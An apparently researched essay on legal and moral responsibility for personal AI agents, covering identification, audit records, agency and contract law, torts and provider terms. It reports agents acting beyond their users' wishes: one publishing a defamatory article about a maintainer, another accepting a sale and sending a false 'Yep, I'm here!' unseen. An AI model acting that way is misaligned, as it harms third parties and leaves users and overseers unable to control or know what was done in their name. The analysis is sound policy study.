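Sparrow argued that a just war requires somebody to be responsible for the deaths, and that it would therefore be wrong to deploy weapons for which nobody can be responsible. By the same reasoning, anyone who accepts the responsibility-gap argument has a reason not to run an unsupervised agent. If they run one anyway, others can blame them for that choice.

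The argument therefore does not show that nobody was responsible in the matplotlib case. Shambaugh wrote that whoever deploys an agent is responsible for it in theory, but that in practice it is impossible to find out whose computer it runs on.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

People can also be too quick to blame someone. Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human in an automated system can similarly absorb the blame and protect the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and left the crew to fly by hand in conditions they had little practice with.

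Approval buttons could do the same to users of personal agents. If the fortieth message a carer approves in an evening reveals a friend's illness, the record will show that she approved it, but not that the provider wore her out with trivial questions or that the prompt hid the sensitive sentence under a heading such as "Reply to Ana". The provider could point to her approval as proof that a person was in control.

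A fair test of whether someone is responsible for an agent's act is what they could reasonably have done about it, given what they knew. MJ Rathbun's operator could have asked to see any article that named somebody, or switched the agent off once the complaints arrived. Matt Robb had much less control over his keyboard sale because he didn't know a buyer was waiting. His choice of "Allow Always" is a poor reason to hold him responsible for the agent's message, "Yep, I'm here!"

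The operator could still be a partial crumple zone, taking some blame that belongs to others. If the operator took all the blame, OpenClaw's developers would have less reason to reconsider a default file that invites agents to rewrite themselves.

### Identifying agents and their operators

Shambaugh knew MJ Rathbun was an AI agent when he closed its request, and the agent didn't pretend to be a person. A label identifying it as AI would have changed nothing, because he still would have had no way to trace the agent to a person.

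Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that the law will need two kinds of identity for AI agents. A thin identity ties an AI's act to a human or company behind it. A thick identity identifies the AI itself as one continuing thing, which is difficult because agents can copy themselves, split and merge. The agent MJ Rathbun kept the same name and account while its models changed and its personality file could change, so someone who trusted the name still couldn't be sure that the same model, with the same instructions, had written both the attack and the apology.

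Shambaugh mainly needed the thin kind. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) argues that attributing an agent's actions to a particular person or other legal entity can help others trust the agent. Attribution could also make operators more careful, because someone who expects complaints addressed to them by name has a reason to read what their agent publishes.

How much an identifier helps depends on what it is attached to. On Moltbook, an owner claims an agent by posting a verification code on X, according to *We sent an undercover agent to lurk on Moltbook*. That proves only that the owner controls an X account, which Shambaugh notes needn't be verified. An email address that the operator created for the experiment wouldn't identify the operator any better.

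If GitHub had required a verified operator for each agent's account, it could have passed Shambaugh's complaint to a real person that day. The requirement might also have discouraged the experiment. But OpenClaw runs on people's own computers, so no central company can make every user register. Someone planning harassment could leave the agent unregistered or pass it off as a person. Registration would therefore help more if the operator was careless, as Shambaugh thinks most likely, than if the attack was deliberate.

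Open-source projects can also require a person's name without registering agents. Some projects have contributors add a "Signed-off-by" line to certify that they have the right to submit their code. The guidelines from Scientific Python, a community of projects, forbid an AI to add this line because certification is a legal act that only a human can perform. If matplotlib had required a sign-off and the operator had followed the rule, the request would either have carried a person's name or not have been made. The rule wouldn't have covered an article on the agent's own website.

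### Records of a particular act

Knowing who ran the agent still wouldn't show what they had told it to do. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences*, a summary of an expert workshop, points out that current logging assumes an identifiable human behind each online action. GitHub's data could show when MJ Rathbun's account was active, but not whether a person had just sent it a message.

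Settling that would require a record for this one article, showing the model that wrote it, the personality file as it stood that morning, the last instruction from a person and any approval before publication. With that record, Shambaugh could have established most of what he could only give odds on, and seen whether the operator or the agent had written the line about not backing down.

Keeping a reliable record is difficult because the operator can edit anything stored on their own machine, and each model company holds only the part of the work that passed through its service. Srinivasan (2026) argues that proposed rules for agents wrongly assume a single system with a clear line from developer to deployer to user. She wants policymakers to require traceability before harms involving several companies' systems reach the courts. MJ Rathbun posed a similar problem because it rotated between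 models, even though one person was running it.

One partial solution is a digital fingerprint, a short code that software calculates from a file and that changes whenever the file does. Each time an agent publishes something, OpenClaw could send an outside service a fingerprint of the personality file and recent instructions. The fingerprint wouldn't disclose what the files contained, but it would reveal if an operator later produced an altered version. This wouldn't help if the operator deleted the files or changed the software to send false fingerprints.

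Even a complete record would resolve only the questions of evidence and causation. If it proved that nobody ordered the article, people would still have to decide how responsible an operator should be when an agent acts without orders. The record also wouldn't have stopped the article from appearing. The instructions and messages in such records often contain other people's information, so keeping them for years would create a privacy risk.

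### Somewhere to complain

Shambaugh had no private way to reach the person behind the agent. He published an appeal asking its owner to contact him, anonymously if they preferred, and asked anyone running an OpenClaw agent to check whether it was theirs. The operator took six days to come forward. A well-known programmer can draw public attention to a complaint like this, but Ana or the man who wanted Robb's keyboard would find that much harder.

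Shambaugh could complain to the agent, and it apologised. But the article stayed up, and he took that as a sign that no operator was paying attention. Agents can also concede too much when people press them, as Ash did. A useful complaint route has to reach a person who can stop the agent, correct what it published and explain what happened.

An agent's profile could include a contact address that forwards messages to its operator without revealing the operator's identity. If the operator didn't answer within a day, say, the platform could suspend the agent until they did. In the matplotlib case, this would probably have stopped MJ Rathbun days earlier and might have gotten the article taken down before so many people read it. It couldn't have prevented the article from being published, and people would have copied it anyway.

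Complainants don't always want deletion. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut down the agent but asked GitHub to keep the agent's account online as a public record. From the start, he also wanted to know which model the agent had used and what was in its personality file. A form with only a "remove" button wouldn't have given him any of this. Complaint routes of any kind seem rare, judging by the documents Shi and DiFranzo examined.

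People who dislike AI agents could also abuse complaint routes by sending hundreds of false reports to get a harmless agent suspended. The platform would need to review the disputed act before suspending the agent for more than a short time, and that takes staff time.

### The cost to anonymity

Tracing an act to a responsible person would be easier if every agent publicly displayed its operator's name, but the operator could then face punishment far worse than the offence. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location and background but didn't publish them, because he didn't want a witch hunt. Many people also have good reasons to work under a pseudonym. An employee might use an agent to publish evidence of wrongdoing, and someone who has left a violent partner might want to contribute to software without being found.

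One compromise would be to identify agents the way we identify cars. Anyone can see a number plate, but only certain people may find out who keeps the car. A platform or registry could give each agent a public number, forward complaints to its operator, and reveal the operator's name only under a court order or for a similarly serious reason. Shambaugh would have received an answer without learning the operator's name, and could have gone to court if the answer wasn't good enough.

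The registry would still hold names that hackers could steal and governments could demand. That risk is a strong reason not to require registration for every agent that runs on somebody's own computer. The case for requiring registration is better where an agent publishes material about named people or writes to strangers, because those people have no other way to reach its operator.

For most of the social tasks that people delegate, tracing the act to a person is hardly an issue. Ana already knows whose name is on the email about the fever, and she could learn nothing more from a registry. She needs to know whether her friend asked for the lie, and she has to rely on her friend's honesty or on a record that only her friend can open.

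## What the user is legally liable for

Even if Ana could prove that the fever was a lie, she would have no legal claim worth bringing. Courts in common-law countries such as the United States, Canada and England presume that friends don't intend their dinner plans to be legally binding, and Ana lost little more than some soup. The law matters more when an agent's message sells something, costs somebody money, damages a reputation or frightens its reader. Many of the rules for those cases depend on what the user meant or knew, so they are awkward to apply when the user never saw the message.

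### Authority in agency law

US courts often follow the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the American Law Institute's 2006 summary of the common law. It defines agency as a relationship in which one person (the principal) and another (the agent) both agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. Under settled law, a human agent can bind the principal through actual authority, apparent authority or ratification.

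Actual authority covers what the agent reasonably understands the principal to want, including details the principal left open. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) give the example of a principal who asks for a document to go by overnight mail without naming a courier, so the agent may choose one. A human agent who spent $150 when the principal had set a $100 limit might have to pay the extra $50.

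Apparent authority protects third parties who reasonably believe, because of something the principal has said or done, that the agent has permission to act. A company that gives someone the title of vice-president and a matching business card can't easily escape a contract by citing a private limit on that person's powers.

Ratification means accepting an unauthorised act afterwards. If Jason Yeh had gone to the dinner after learning that Instinct had booked a table, he would have ratified the booking. A user must know the important facts about an act to ratify it, so they can't ratify a message they have never heard of.

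### Why software is not a legal agent

An AI agent doesn't meet the Restatement's definition of an agent because it isn't a legal person and can't consent. The official commentary treats computer programs as tools, describing them as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them".

Shruti Rajagopalan argues in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) that making AI systems legal persons, as some scholars propose, is neither necessary nor sufficient. Companies, temple idols and rivers have been legal persons, but they have always had human officeholders whom a court could question, prosecute or replace, and an AI agent may have none.

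Courts may still borrow from agency law, because an AI agent acts for its user much as a human agent acts for a principal, and the rules protecting outsiders depend on the principal's conduct rather than the agent's state of mind. According to a law firm's guide on Mondaq, US courts will probably treat settings and permission toggles as evidence of express authority, and a user's habit of letting the agent do certain tasks as evidence of implied authority. It is not yet settled, according to the guide, when a consumer's agent can bind the consumer.

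Treating an AI agent as just a tool is simpler than treating it like a human agent, but harsher on the user. The agent's message is then the user's own, whether or not the user authorised it. If courts instead treat it like a human agent, the user can escape a deal that the agent had neither actual nor apparent authority to make.

Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, finds agency law more useful for identifying problems than for solving them. Under the Restatement, agents should interpret instructions as the principal would reasonably mean them, ask in some cases of doubt, and pass on facts the principal would want to know. By that standard, Muse should have told Matt Robb that a buyer was coming. But Kolt points out that researchers can't yet establish what an AI agent "knows", and he doubts that the usual ways of controlling human agents, such as incentives, monitoring and penalties,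 will work on software that acts so fast and at such scale.

Riedl and Desai are more concerned with loyalty and third parties, which they think computer scientists have neglected. Suppose a user wants an item for under $500, and the agent finds it at $425 and $450 but buys the $450 one because the agent's provider has a deal with that seller. The user gets the item within budget and may never learn about the cheaper offer, but a human agent who did this would have breached the duty of loyalty.

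Third parties also lose the option of suing the agent. A seller can sue a human agent who causes a loss by exceeding her authority, but nobody can sue Muse, so the seller has to pursue the user or the provider. Riedl and Desai want developers to train agents to disclose whom they represent. They expect card checks and refunds to catch many bad purchases, but acknowledge that an agent can make promises before any payment system gets involved. Robb's Marketplace chat happened at that stage.

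### Contracts made by software

US state laws have long allowed software to take part in making contracts. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999, is in force in every state except New York, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Section 14 of the act allows two programs to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did, as worded in the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14*. It also allows a program to form a contract with a person.

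The drafters' commentary says that the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. It calls such a program a tool and says that the tool's user is generally responsible for the results. The drafters also foresaw programs that learn from experience and rewrite their own instructions, and left it to the courts to adapt the definition to these programs.

Section 14 removes the objection that no human agreed to the terms, but it leaves the terms and most other questions to ordinary contract law. The federal E-SIGN Act similarly protects contracts made by electronic agents only if the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Neither statute specifies when a message that an agent improvised against its user's wishes is legally attributable to the user.

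In Canada, Ontario's *Electronic Commerce Act, 2000* defines an electronic agent as a program that acts or responds without an individual reviewing the action at the time. Muse fits this definition. Section 20, as passed, allows a contract to be formed between such a program and an individual, or between two programs.

### Was the keyboard sold?

Robb lives in Toronto and the buyer came to his door, so Ontario law would probably govern the sale. A Marketplace listing is normally an invitation to make offers. The buyer offered a price, which reports call a lowball but don't state, and Muse accepted it. Under section 20, software can accept an offer, so the remaining question is whether Muse's acceptance counts as Robb's.

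If agency law is applied by analogy, Robb has a fair defence. Muse's actual authority to accept was doubtful, and apparent authority is an awkward fit because the buyer did not know there was an agent and thought he was talking to Robb. SMARTmania reports that Robb later proposed labelling such messages "Sent By Muse" because buyers had no reliable way to tell who was writing.

If the agent is treated as a tool, the buyer has the better case. Ontario courts judge agreement by how a reasonable person would understand the parties' words and conduct. The reply looked like an acceptance, and it came from Robb's account through software he had permitted to answer buyers. An Ontario court would probably find a contract at the lower price, but no court appears to have decided such a case.

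Robb wouldn't get much help from the statute if he tried to withdraw because of the error. Section 21 protects an individual who makes a material mistake while dealing with someone else's program, if the program gave no chance to correct it. The individual must report the mistake promptly and must not keep the benefit. A buyer who typed $150 instead of $15 could use this rule, but Robb couldn't, because the program was his own. The American model law has a similar rule with the same limit.

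Robb would have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake. In Ontario and the US, when only one party is mistaken, that party can usually escape the contract only if the other knew or should have known about the mistake. A buyer who haggles over a used keyboard and gets a low price has no reason to suspect a mistake. By choosing "Allow Always", Robb also arguably took the risk that Muse would agree to something he disliked.

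If the buyer had also used an agent, a court would have to decide whose knowledge counts. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced a version of this question in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), after trading software had exchanged cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate. The court considered what the programmer of the software that profited had known or believed, and let the trades stand. That approach suited a program that did only what its programmer had written, but a language model composes its replies, so its programmer may never have considered anything like the deal in question.

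A more flexible rule in the Virginia Code lets a court grant relief when two electronic agents reach a deal through "electronic mistake". But the rule belongs to a statute on software and data transactions, so it wouldn't cover the sale of a keyboard.

Robb didn't ratify the sale. In the first message he wrote himself, about a day later, he told the buyer that Muse had arranged the visit without his approval, according to Actualno, a Bulgarian news site relaying a *Guardian* report. His failure to ratify would matter if Muse had lacked authority to make the sale, but if a contract already existed, disowning it would be a breach.

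For a breach, the buyer could claim the value of the bargain he lost. If the price was CA$10 and a similar used keyboard would have cost him CA$50, he could claim CA$40. He could instead claim the cost of the journey, but he couldn't normally claim both, because he would have paid for the journey even if the sale had gone ahead.

Without a contract, the buyer could argue that Robb had carelessly misled him. He would have to show a relationship close enough to create a duty of care, a false statement, reasonable reliance and a loss. "Yep, I'm here!" is the obvious false statement, but it arrived twelve minutes after he did, so it could have caused only the last eleven minutes of his wait. He had made the trip because of the agreed pickup. The claim would not be worth the court fee, and the two made up. The buyer later came back and bought something else.

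### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known ruling on a company's AI messages is also about a careless statement. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could apply for a bereavement fare after travelling. Air Canada's policy didn't allow this, and the airline refused him a refund. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay him about CA$812, including CA$650.88 for the fare difference.

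Air Canada argued, as the tribunal understood it, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website. It found the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt won without showing that any employee knew what the chatbot had told him.

The decision concerned negligent misrepresentation, so it doesn't establish that a chatbot can make contracts. The tribunal handles small claims, and its rulings don't bind other courts. Applying the decision to a private user relies on an analogy that isn't very close, since customers have more reason to rely on an airline's website than on a stranger selling a keyboard.

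Later rulings support the same conclusion but also concern businesses. Two weeks after *Moffatt*, a regional court in Kiel, Germany, held a business-information website responsible for false information about a company, although software had processed and published it automatically. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let job applicants pursue discrimination claims on the theory that Workday, which supplied AI screening tools, had acted as the employers' agent. According to Mondaq's guide, this suggests that suppliers can be directly liable. But Workday is a company, so the ruling doesn't make software an agent. None of these decisions settles an individual's liability for a message sent by a personal agent.

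### What the user must have known

A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which a court can award damages. The table covers the torts most likely to arise from an agent's messages, along with some related statutes and a crime.

| Claim | State of mind required | Can a user who didn't know of the message have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence (US and Canada) | None, but the conduct must be careless | Yes |
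| Defaming a private person (US) | Usually at least negligence about the truth | Probably |
| Defaming a public figure (US) | Knowledge of falsity, or reckless disregard for the truth | Hardly ever |
| Cyberstalking (US federal crime) | Intent to harass, intimidate or injure, among others | No |
| Harassment (England) | Knew or ought to have known that it was harassment | Possibly |
| Artificial-voice calls (US) | None for basic damages | Yes |

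The requirements in the middle column are settled, but the answers in the right column are inferences, because no court appears to have applied these rules to a message that a personal agent sent without its user seeing it.

### Negligence

A user can be negligent in choosing, setting up or supervising an agent. Not knowing about the message is no defence if a reasonable person would have foreseen that kind of harm and taken a precaution. Robb told the Associated Press that the keyboard sale could have gone much worse if a stranger had turned up at the house of "someone more vulnerable", the Los Angeles Times reports. Suppose an agent gives a stranger the address of the user's flatmate, who is hiding from a violent former partner, and the stranger passes it on. If the agent had given out addresses before and the user had left the permission on, the flatmate would have a strong case against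 the user.

The type of harm limits most other claims. Courts in the US and Canada readily recognise a duty to avoid causing physical injury, but allow claims for purely financial loss or distress only in narrower circumstances. Ben might have no claim in negligence for his embarrassment, even if he could show that his friend was careless to let an agent discuss Ben's cancer.

Employers are liable for torts their employees commit at work, even if the employers were careful. A court could apply the same rule to AI agents, which would make careful users liable too. But people who hire an independent contractor, such as a plumber, usually aren't liable for the contractor's negligence. A personal agent resembles both an employee and a contractor in some ways, and no court appears to have decided which comparison applies.

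Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, Mondaq reports. The person suing must still prove the rest of the case, including carelessness where the claim requires it.

The standard of reasonable care is likely to change. Mondaq's guide warns businesses that light supervision of agents may seem reasonable now but negligent once better practices are common. Leaving "always allow" on could likewise come to be seen as negligent for users, particularly after a provider has clearly explained the risk.

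### Defamation and the matplotlib article

To win a defamation case in the US, Scott Shambaugh would have to show that the operator published a false statement of fact about him to others, with the required degree of fault. A court could treat the claims in the agent's article that he was insecure or protecting a "little fiefdom" as opinion, which the law protects unless it implies false facts. He would have a stronger case if he relied on the details he says the agent invented.

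A person can publish something negligently as well as deliberately. A court could find that MJ Rathbun's operator negligently published the article by telling the agent to blog often and respond without asking, even if the operator never read the article.

The degree of fault Shambaugh must prove depends on whether he is a public figure. If he is a private person, negligence about the truth is usually enough, and an operator who arranged no check looks negligent. If he is a public figure, American law requires him to prove actual malice, meaning that the operator knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. The US Supreme Court has held that such recklessness requires the operator to have had serious doubts about the statement's truth. An operator who hasn't read an article can hardly doubt what it says, so the rule would favour that operator over one who read the draft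 and felt uneasy.

Shambaugh was probably a private person when the article appeared. He helped maintain well-known software, but few people outside programming knew his name, and a defendant can't make someone a public figure by attacking them.

The operator might also be liable for leaving the article up. Under a traditional American rule, someone who knows that defamatory words are on their property, such as on a wall, and unreasonably fails to remove them can be liable for the continuing publication. The rule would apply to an agent's website only by analogy. The operator knew about the complaints within days, so ignorance is a weaker excuse for leaving the article up after that.

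Under English law, by contrast, the person suing doesn't have to prove that the defendant knew or should have known the statement was false, but the defendant must have been responsible for publishing it. In *Bunt v Tilley* (2006), the High Court required knowing involvement in publishing the words or a general responsibility like an editor's. An operator who sets up an agent to run a blog seems rather like an editor who didn't read the day's edition. Nobody has publicly established where the operator lives, so it isn't clear which country's law would apply.

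### Harassment

Suppose a user tells an agent to "sort things out" with a former partner, and the agent sends her forty messages in a week. The US federal cyberstalking statute requires a course of conduct (at least two acts) and an intent such as to harass or intimidate the victim. A user who hasn't seen the messages lacks that intent. If he reads her pleas to stop and leaves the agent running, a prosecutor could use that as evidence of intent.

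The rule for threats is slightly easier to meet. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that a state prosecuting someone for threats must prove at least recklessness, meaning that the speaker consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take the words as threatening violence. A user who has never seen the agent threaten anyone will rarely be reckless in this sense, but one who keeps using it after seeing it make threats might be.

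In England, the Protection from Harassment Act 1997 covers people who knew or ought to have known that their conduct amounted to harassment. The test for "ought to have known" is whether a reasonable person with the same information would think it did. The Court of Appeal applied the Act to automated messages in *Ferguson v British Gas* (2009), in which a former customer had received a series of bills and threatening letters for money she didn't owe. The company argued that a computer had generated the letters. The court answered that people were responsible for programming it and let her claim go ahead.

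The customer's repeated complaints gave British Gas plenty of information to recognise the problem. By analogy, a user who receives complaints about an agent may be liable in England even if he ignores them. What he "ought to know" is much less clear if the agent receives all the complaints and never passes them on.

### Automated calls

The US Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 can make users liable even if they meant no harm. With some exceptions, it forbids calling mobile phones and homes with an artificial or prerecorded voice unless the person called has consented. Someone who receives such a call can sue for actual losses or $500 per call, whichever is greater, and a court can triple the award if the violation was wilful or knowing. A user whose agent calls five people without their consent could owe $2,500, or as much as $7,500 for knowing violations.

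In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. The Supreme Court held in 2025 that trial courts don't have to follow the FCC's interpretation of the Act, but its reading of "artificial" matches the word's ordinary meaning.

Consent will often protect people who call their friends. The FCC has long held that people who knowingly give out their number invite calls to it unless they say otherwise. It is an open question whether Ana, by giving a friend her number, also agreed to calls from the friend's software. The consent rule mostly doesn't cover business landlines, so an agent may generally call a restaurant without prior consent, but FCC rules still require artificial-voice calls to begin by identifying the person or business responsible.

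It is also unsettled whether the user or the provider counts as the caller. The FCC considers who took the steps needed to place the call and how closely others were involved. A user who asks the agent to call a particular number is probably the caller, but the provider is the more likely caller if the agent decides to call on its own.

Text messages carry less legal risk. The Act's separate rules on automatic dialling cover only equipment that uses a random or sequential number generator, as the Supreme Court held in *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021). An agent that texts a chosen friend doesn't normally use one.

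### Judging agents by objective standards

Rules that require intent or knowledge could reward people for handing risky communication to software and not looking at it. To close this gap, Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that courts presume an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. Courts would also judge the people who design, maintain and use the program by whether they took reasonable care, even where the law would require recklessness, knowledge or purpose from a human actor. Any stricter standard already in law would still apply.

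Courts already use both techniques. They judge a contracting party's intention by what a reasonable person would have understood, and they disregard whether a negligence defendant meant well. Ayres and Balkin want to prevent anyone from lowering their duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one.

The actual-malice rule and the *Counterman* decision both let some harmful speech by careless people go unpunished, because people who feared lawsuits over honest mistakes would censor themselves. Ayres and Balkin conclude that an AI program doesn't need this protection, because it has no political liberty and doesn't fear lawsuits. They also argue that listeners' interests don't justify the protection, since courts don't excuse a malicious human speaker just because people want to listen.

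The trouble with this argument is that users can fear lawsuits even if their agents can't. A campaigner who has an agent answer hostile comments about a politician is using it to take part in public debate. If she is liable for every careless falsehood, she may stop. Ayres and Balkin partly allow for this by keeping the ordinary defamation rules, with some changes, for people who publish what a model has written. They would find actual malice if someone asks for defamatory material about a public figure without caring whether it is true, and they expect users to take reasonable steps to check a model's claims.

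If the account given by MJ Rathbun's operator is true, no person asked for the article or decided to publish it. When an AI agent does the prompting, Ayres and Balkin favour an approach like product liability, which focuses on the designers. Their general principle also covers people who use an agent, so the operator would have to show reasonable care. They don't explain how to divide responsibility between the operator and the companies.

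Another objection is that a careless operator could face damages meant for a malicious one if a court presumed that MJ Rathbun intended to humiliate Shambaugh and attributed that intention to its operator. It would be fairer to compensate victims under the reasonable-care standard and keep requiring real intent for punishment. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) offers a more selective alternative, in which courts would weigh several factors to decide whether to treat an AI's conduct as intentional under a particular legal rule.

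American courts can't simply adopt the whole proposal either. The actual-malice rule comes from the Supreme Court's reading of the First Amendment, so a state court can't replace it with negligence because an agent wrote the words. The Supreme Court would first have to accept that an agent's speech deserves less protection than its user's. For private people like Ana and, probably, Shambaugh, the change would be much smaller, because most of their defamation claims already require only negligence.

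## What providers answer for, and what platforms may refuse

Ayres and Balkin leave open how to divide responsibility between the person who runs an agent and the companies that supply it. The companies divide it themselves in their terms of service, which users accept when they sign up.

### What the user agrees to

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which cover Claude, make the user responsible for "all Actions", meaning whatever Claude does on the user's behalf. The terms also warn that actions may not "operate as you intended", and tell users to confirm the actions' accuracy independently before relying on them. That is reasonable advice for a draft, but once Claude has sent an email, checking it can't stop a mistake from reaching the recipient.

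Users also promise that they have every permission Anthropic needs to process what they submit. If that includes a connected inbox, the user is promising permission to process Ben's email, which only Ben could give. The terms forbid using Claude's actions to deceive anyone, so a user who asked for the lie about the fever would breach them.

Anthropic excludes liability for damages as far as the law allows. It caps any remaining liability at $100 or the user's last six months of fees, whichever is greater. For someone paying $20 a month, the cap is $120, which would not have covered Jason Yeh's $200 cancellation fee if his agent had been Claude.

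Loyal Agents, a project that wants providers to accept duties of loyalty to their users, compared the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026. All four left most of the risk with the user, and paying for a subscription made no real difference. Google capped its liability at $200 or a year's fees, and xAI, which makes Grok, capped its liability at $100 or the fees paid. The comparison predates Muse and doesn't cover Instinct.

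Business customers can face similar terms. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), by the law firm Dickinson Wright, quotes a provider's updated commercial terms, which make the customer "solely responsible" if the AI makes a mistake. The firm calls this provider one of the biggest builders of agents but doesn't name it. A large business may be able to negotiate such a clause, but a consumer can usually only accept the terms or go without the agent.

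### Why the terms don't bind Ana or Ben

A contract generally binds only the people who agree to it. Ana and Ben never accepted Anthropic's terms, so the terms can't remove any claim they have against the company. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit likewise says that deals between AI vendors and businesses "do not bind consumers or regulators" (quoted in PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?*, 2026).

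Under the terms, the user may still end up paying. Claude's users agree to indemnify Anthropic, which means reimbursing it for claims that arise from their use of the service. Suppose Ben sued Anthropic because Claude had revealed his cancer, and won $5,000. Anthropic could pay him and then demand the $5,000 and its legal costs from his friend, although its own liability to that friend is capped at $120.

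A court might refuse to enforce that demand. In the EU and Britain, a standard term doesn't bind a consumer if it unfairly favours the company, and an unlimited indemnity for the company's own mistakes may well fail that test. American law protects consumers less, but many US courts won't let a company recover the cost of its own negligence unless the contract clearly allows it.

### Claims against the provider

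Keeping a claim helps only people who have one. The table applies the main legal routes to three harms, assuming the agent's design was at fault. The entries are inferences from general rules, because no court appears to have decided a case about a personal agent's messages.

| Route | Humiliation | A broken friendship | A leaked address |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU product liability | Only if it causes a medically recognised illness | No | Only if injury or damage follows |
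| US product liability | Rarely | No | Only if injury or damage follows |
| US negligence | Rarely | No | Mainly if injury follows |
| Defamation | If the message is false and harms a reputation | Only for the harm to reputation | No, if the address is correct |
| EU data protection law | If the provider misused personal data | If the provider misused personal data | If the provider broke its own duties |

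The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly covers software, and a provider can be liable for a defective agent even if the provider took reasonable care. Anyone who suffers a kind of harm the directive covers can sue, including a person who never used the agent, and the provider can't exclude this liability by contract. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court may presume that the agent was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, once the claimant has shown that this is likely.

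The main obstacle for Ana and Ben is the directive's list of recoverable damage. It includes death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that isn't used professionally. Under the preamble, purely financial loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination don't trigger liability by themselves. A provider could therefore owe compensation under the directive if its agent deleted a user's family photographs, but not if the agent told Ana about Ben's chemotherapy.

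If a flatmate's violent former partner uses a leaked address to find and attack her, her injuries are a harm on the list, and the attacker's part in them doesn't reduce what the provider owes her. She would still have to show that the agent was defective and that the defect led to the attack. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so she might not be able to claim against OpenClaw's developers.

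Ben would do better under the GDPR, which allows compensation for distress. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that the distress need not reach a minimum level of seriousness, though the claimant must prove that it occurred. Ben would have difficulty proving that the provider, and not only his friend, had broken a duty to him.

US product liability law also focuses on injury and property damage. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida let a mother pursue product claims against a chatbot company after her 14-year-old son killed himself, but only over the app's design, not the ideas its characters expressed. Ana could likewise challenge the design of an agent that sends messages without asking, but she has suffered no physical harm.

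Many American courts require the claimant to show that a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm. If an agent leaked an address, for example, the alternative could be an agent that asks before sharing it. In the invented figures used earlier, asking cost $1 and prevented $16 of expected loss. The same comparison would help to show negligence, but it would not overcome the limits on claims for distress.

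Some American courts made an old exception to those limits, letting people recover damages for distress when a telegraph company carelessly garbled or delayed news of a death. Anyone handling such a message could see how much a mistake would hurt. An agent that writes to the bereaved is in a similar position, so a court might extend the exception to its provider. The exception would not cover a lost friendship by itself, since the law gives people no claim for losing a friend.

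### Whose words they are

In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for the AI summaries in its search results. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, reports that the court rejected Google's argument that users can check the answers themselves, and called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities". The ruling is relevant to social harms because a false statement can damage a reputation without causing physical injury. Schneier also mentions the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac, who is suing Google in Ontario over a summary that falsely called him a sex offender.

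Google presents its summaries to the public as its own product. The keyboard buyer, by contrast, received messages that appeared to come from Matt Robb, so a court could more easily treat them as Robb's. But Meta's software had sent them, and Robb had not read them.

A US provider might also invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability for information that someone else provides. That defence looks weak when the user asked only for help with a dispute and the provider's own model composed an accusation, though it looks stronger if the user dictated the accusation. The law on model-generated text is still unsettled.

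In *Mobley v. Workday*, the court let job applicants treat a software supplier as the employers' agent, which offers another way to hold a supplier directly responsible. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software and was rejected every time. He alleges discrimination based on race, age and disability. In 2025 the court allowed other older applicants to join his age claim, but it has not decided whether Workday discriminated.

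The claim in *Mobley* doesn't require a physical injury, but it relies on federal discrimination laws that protect job applicants and expressly cover an employer's agents. No comparable law requires the user to treat Ana kindly, so she gains nothing from calling the provider the user's agent. *Mobley* would help more if a landlord's AI agent turned away tenants because of their race.

### What AB 316 leaves to prove

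AB 316, the California law that stops defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy, covers both providers and users, but it doesn't make either automatically liable. If Ben sued for negligence, he would still have to prove that the defendant owed him a duty of care and was careless, and that the carelessness caused a kind of harm the law compensates. AB 316 would still let the provider argue that nobody could have foreseen the message, or that most of the fault lay with a user who had chosen "always allow". The user could reply that the provider had made that option misleading.

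### Proposals in Congress

On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes two new forms of liability. Operators could be liable if they knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Developers could face civil and criminal liability if they failed to add reasonable safeguards when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. Federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop offences.

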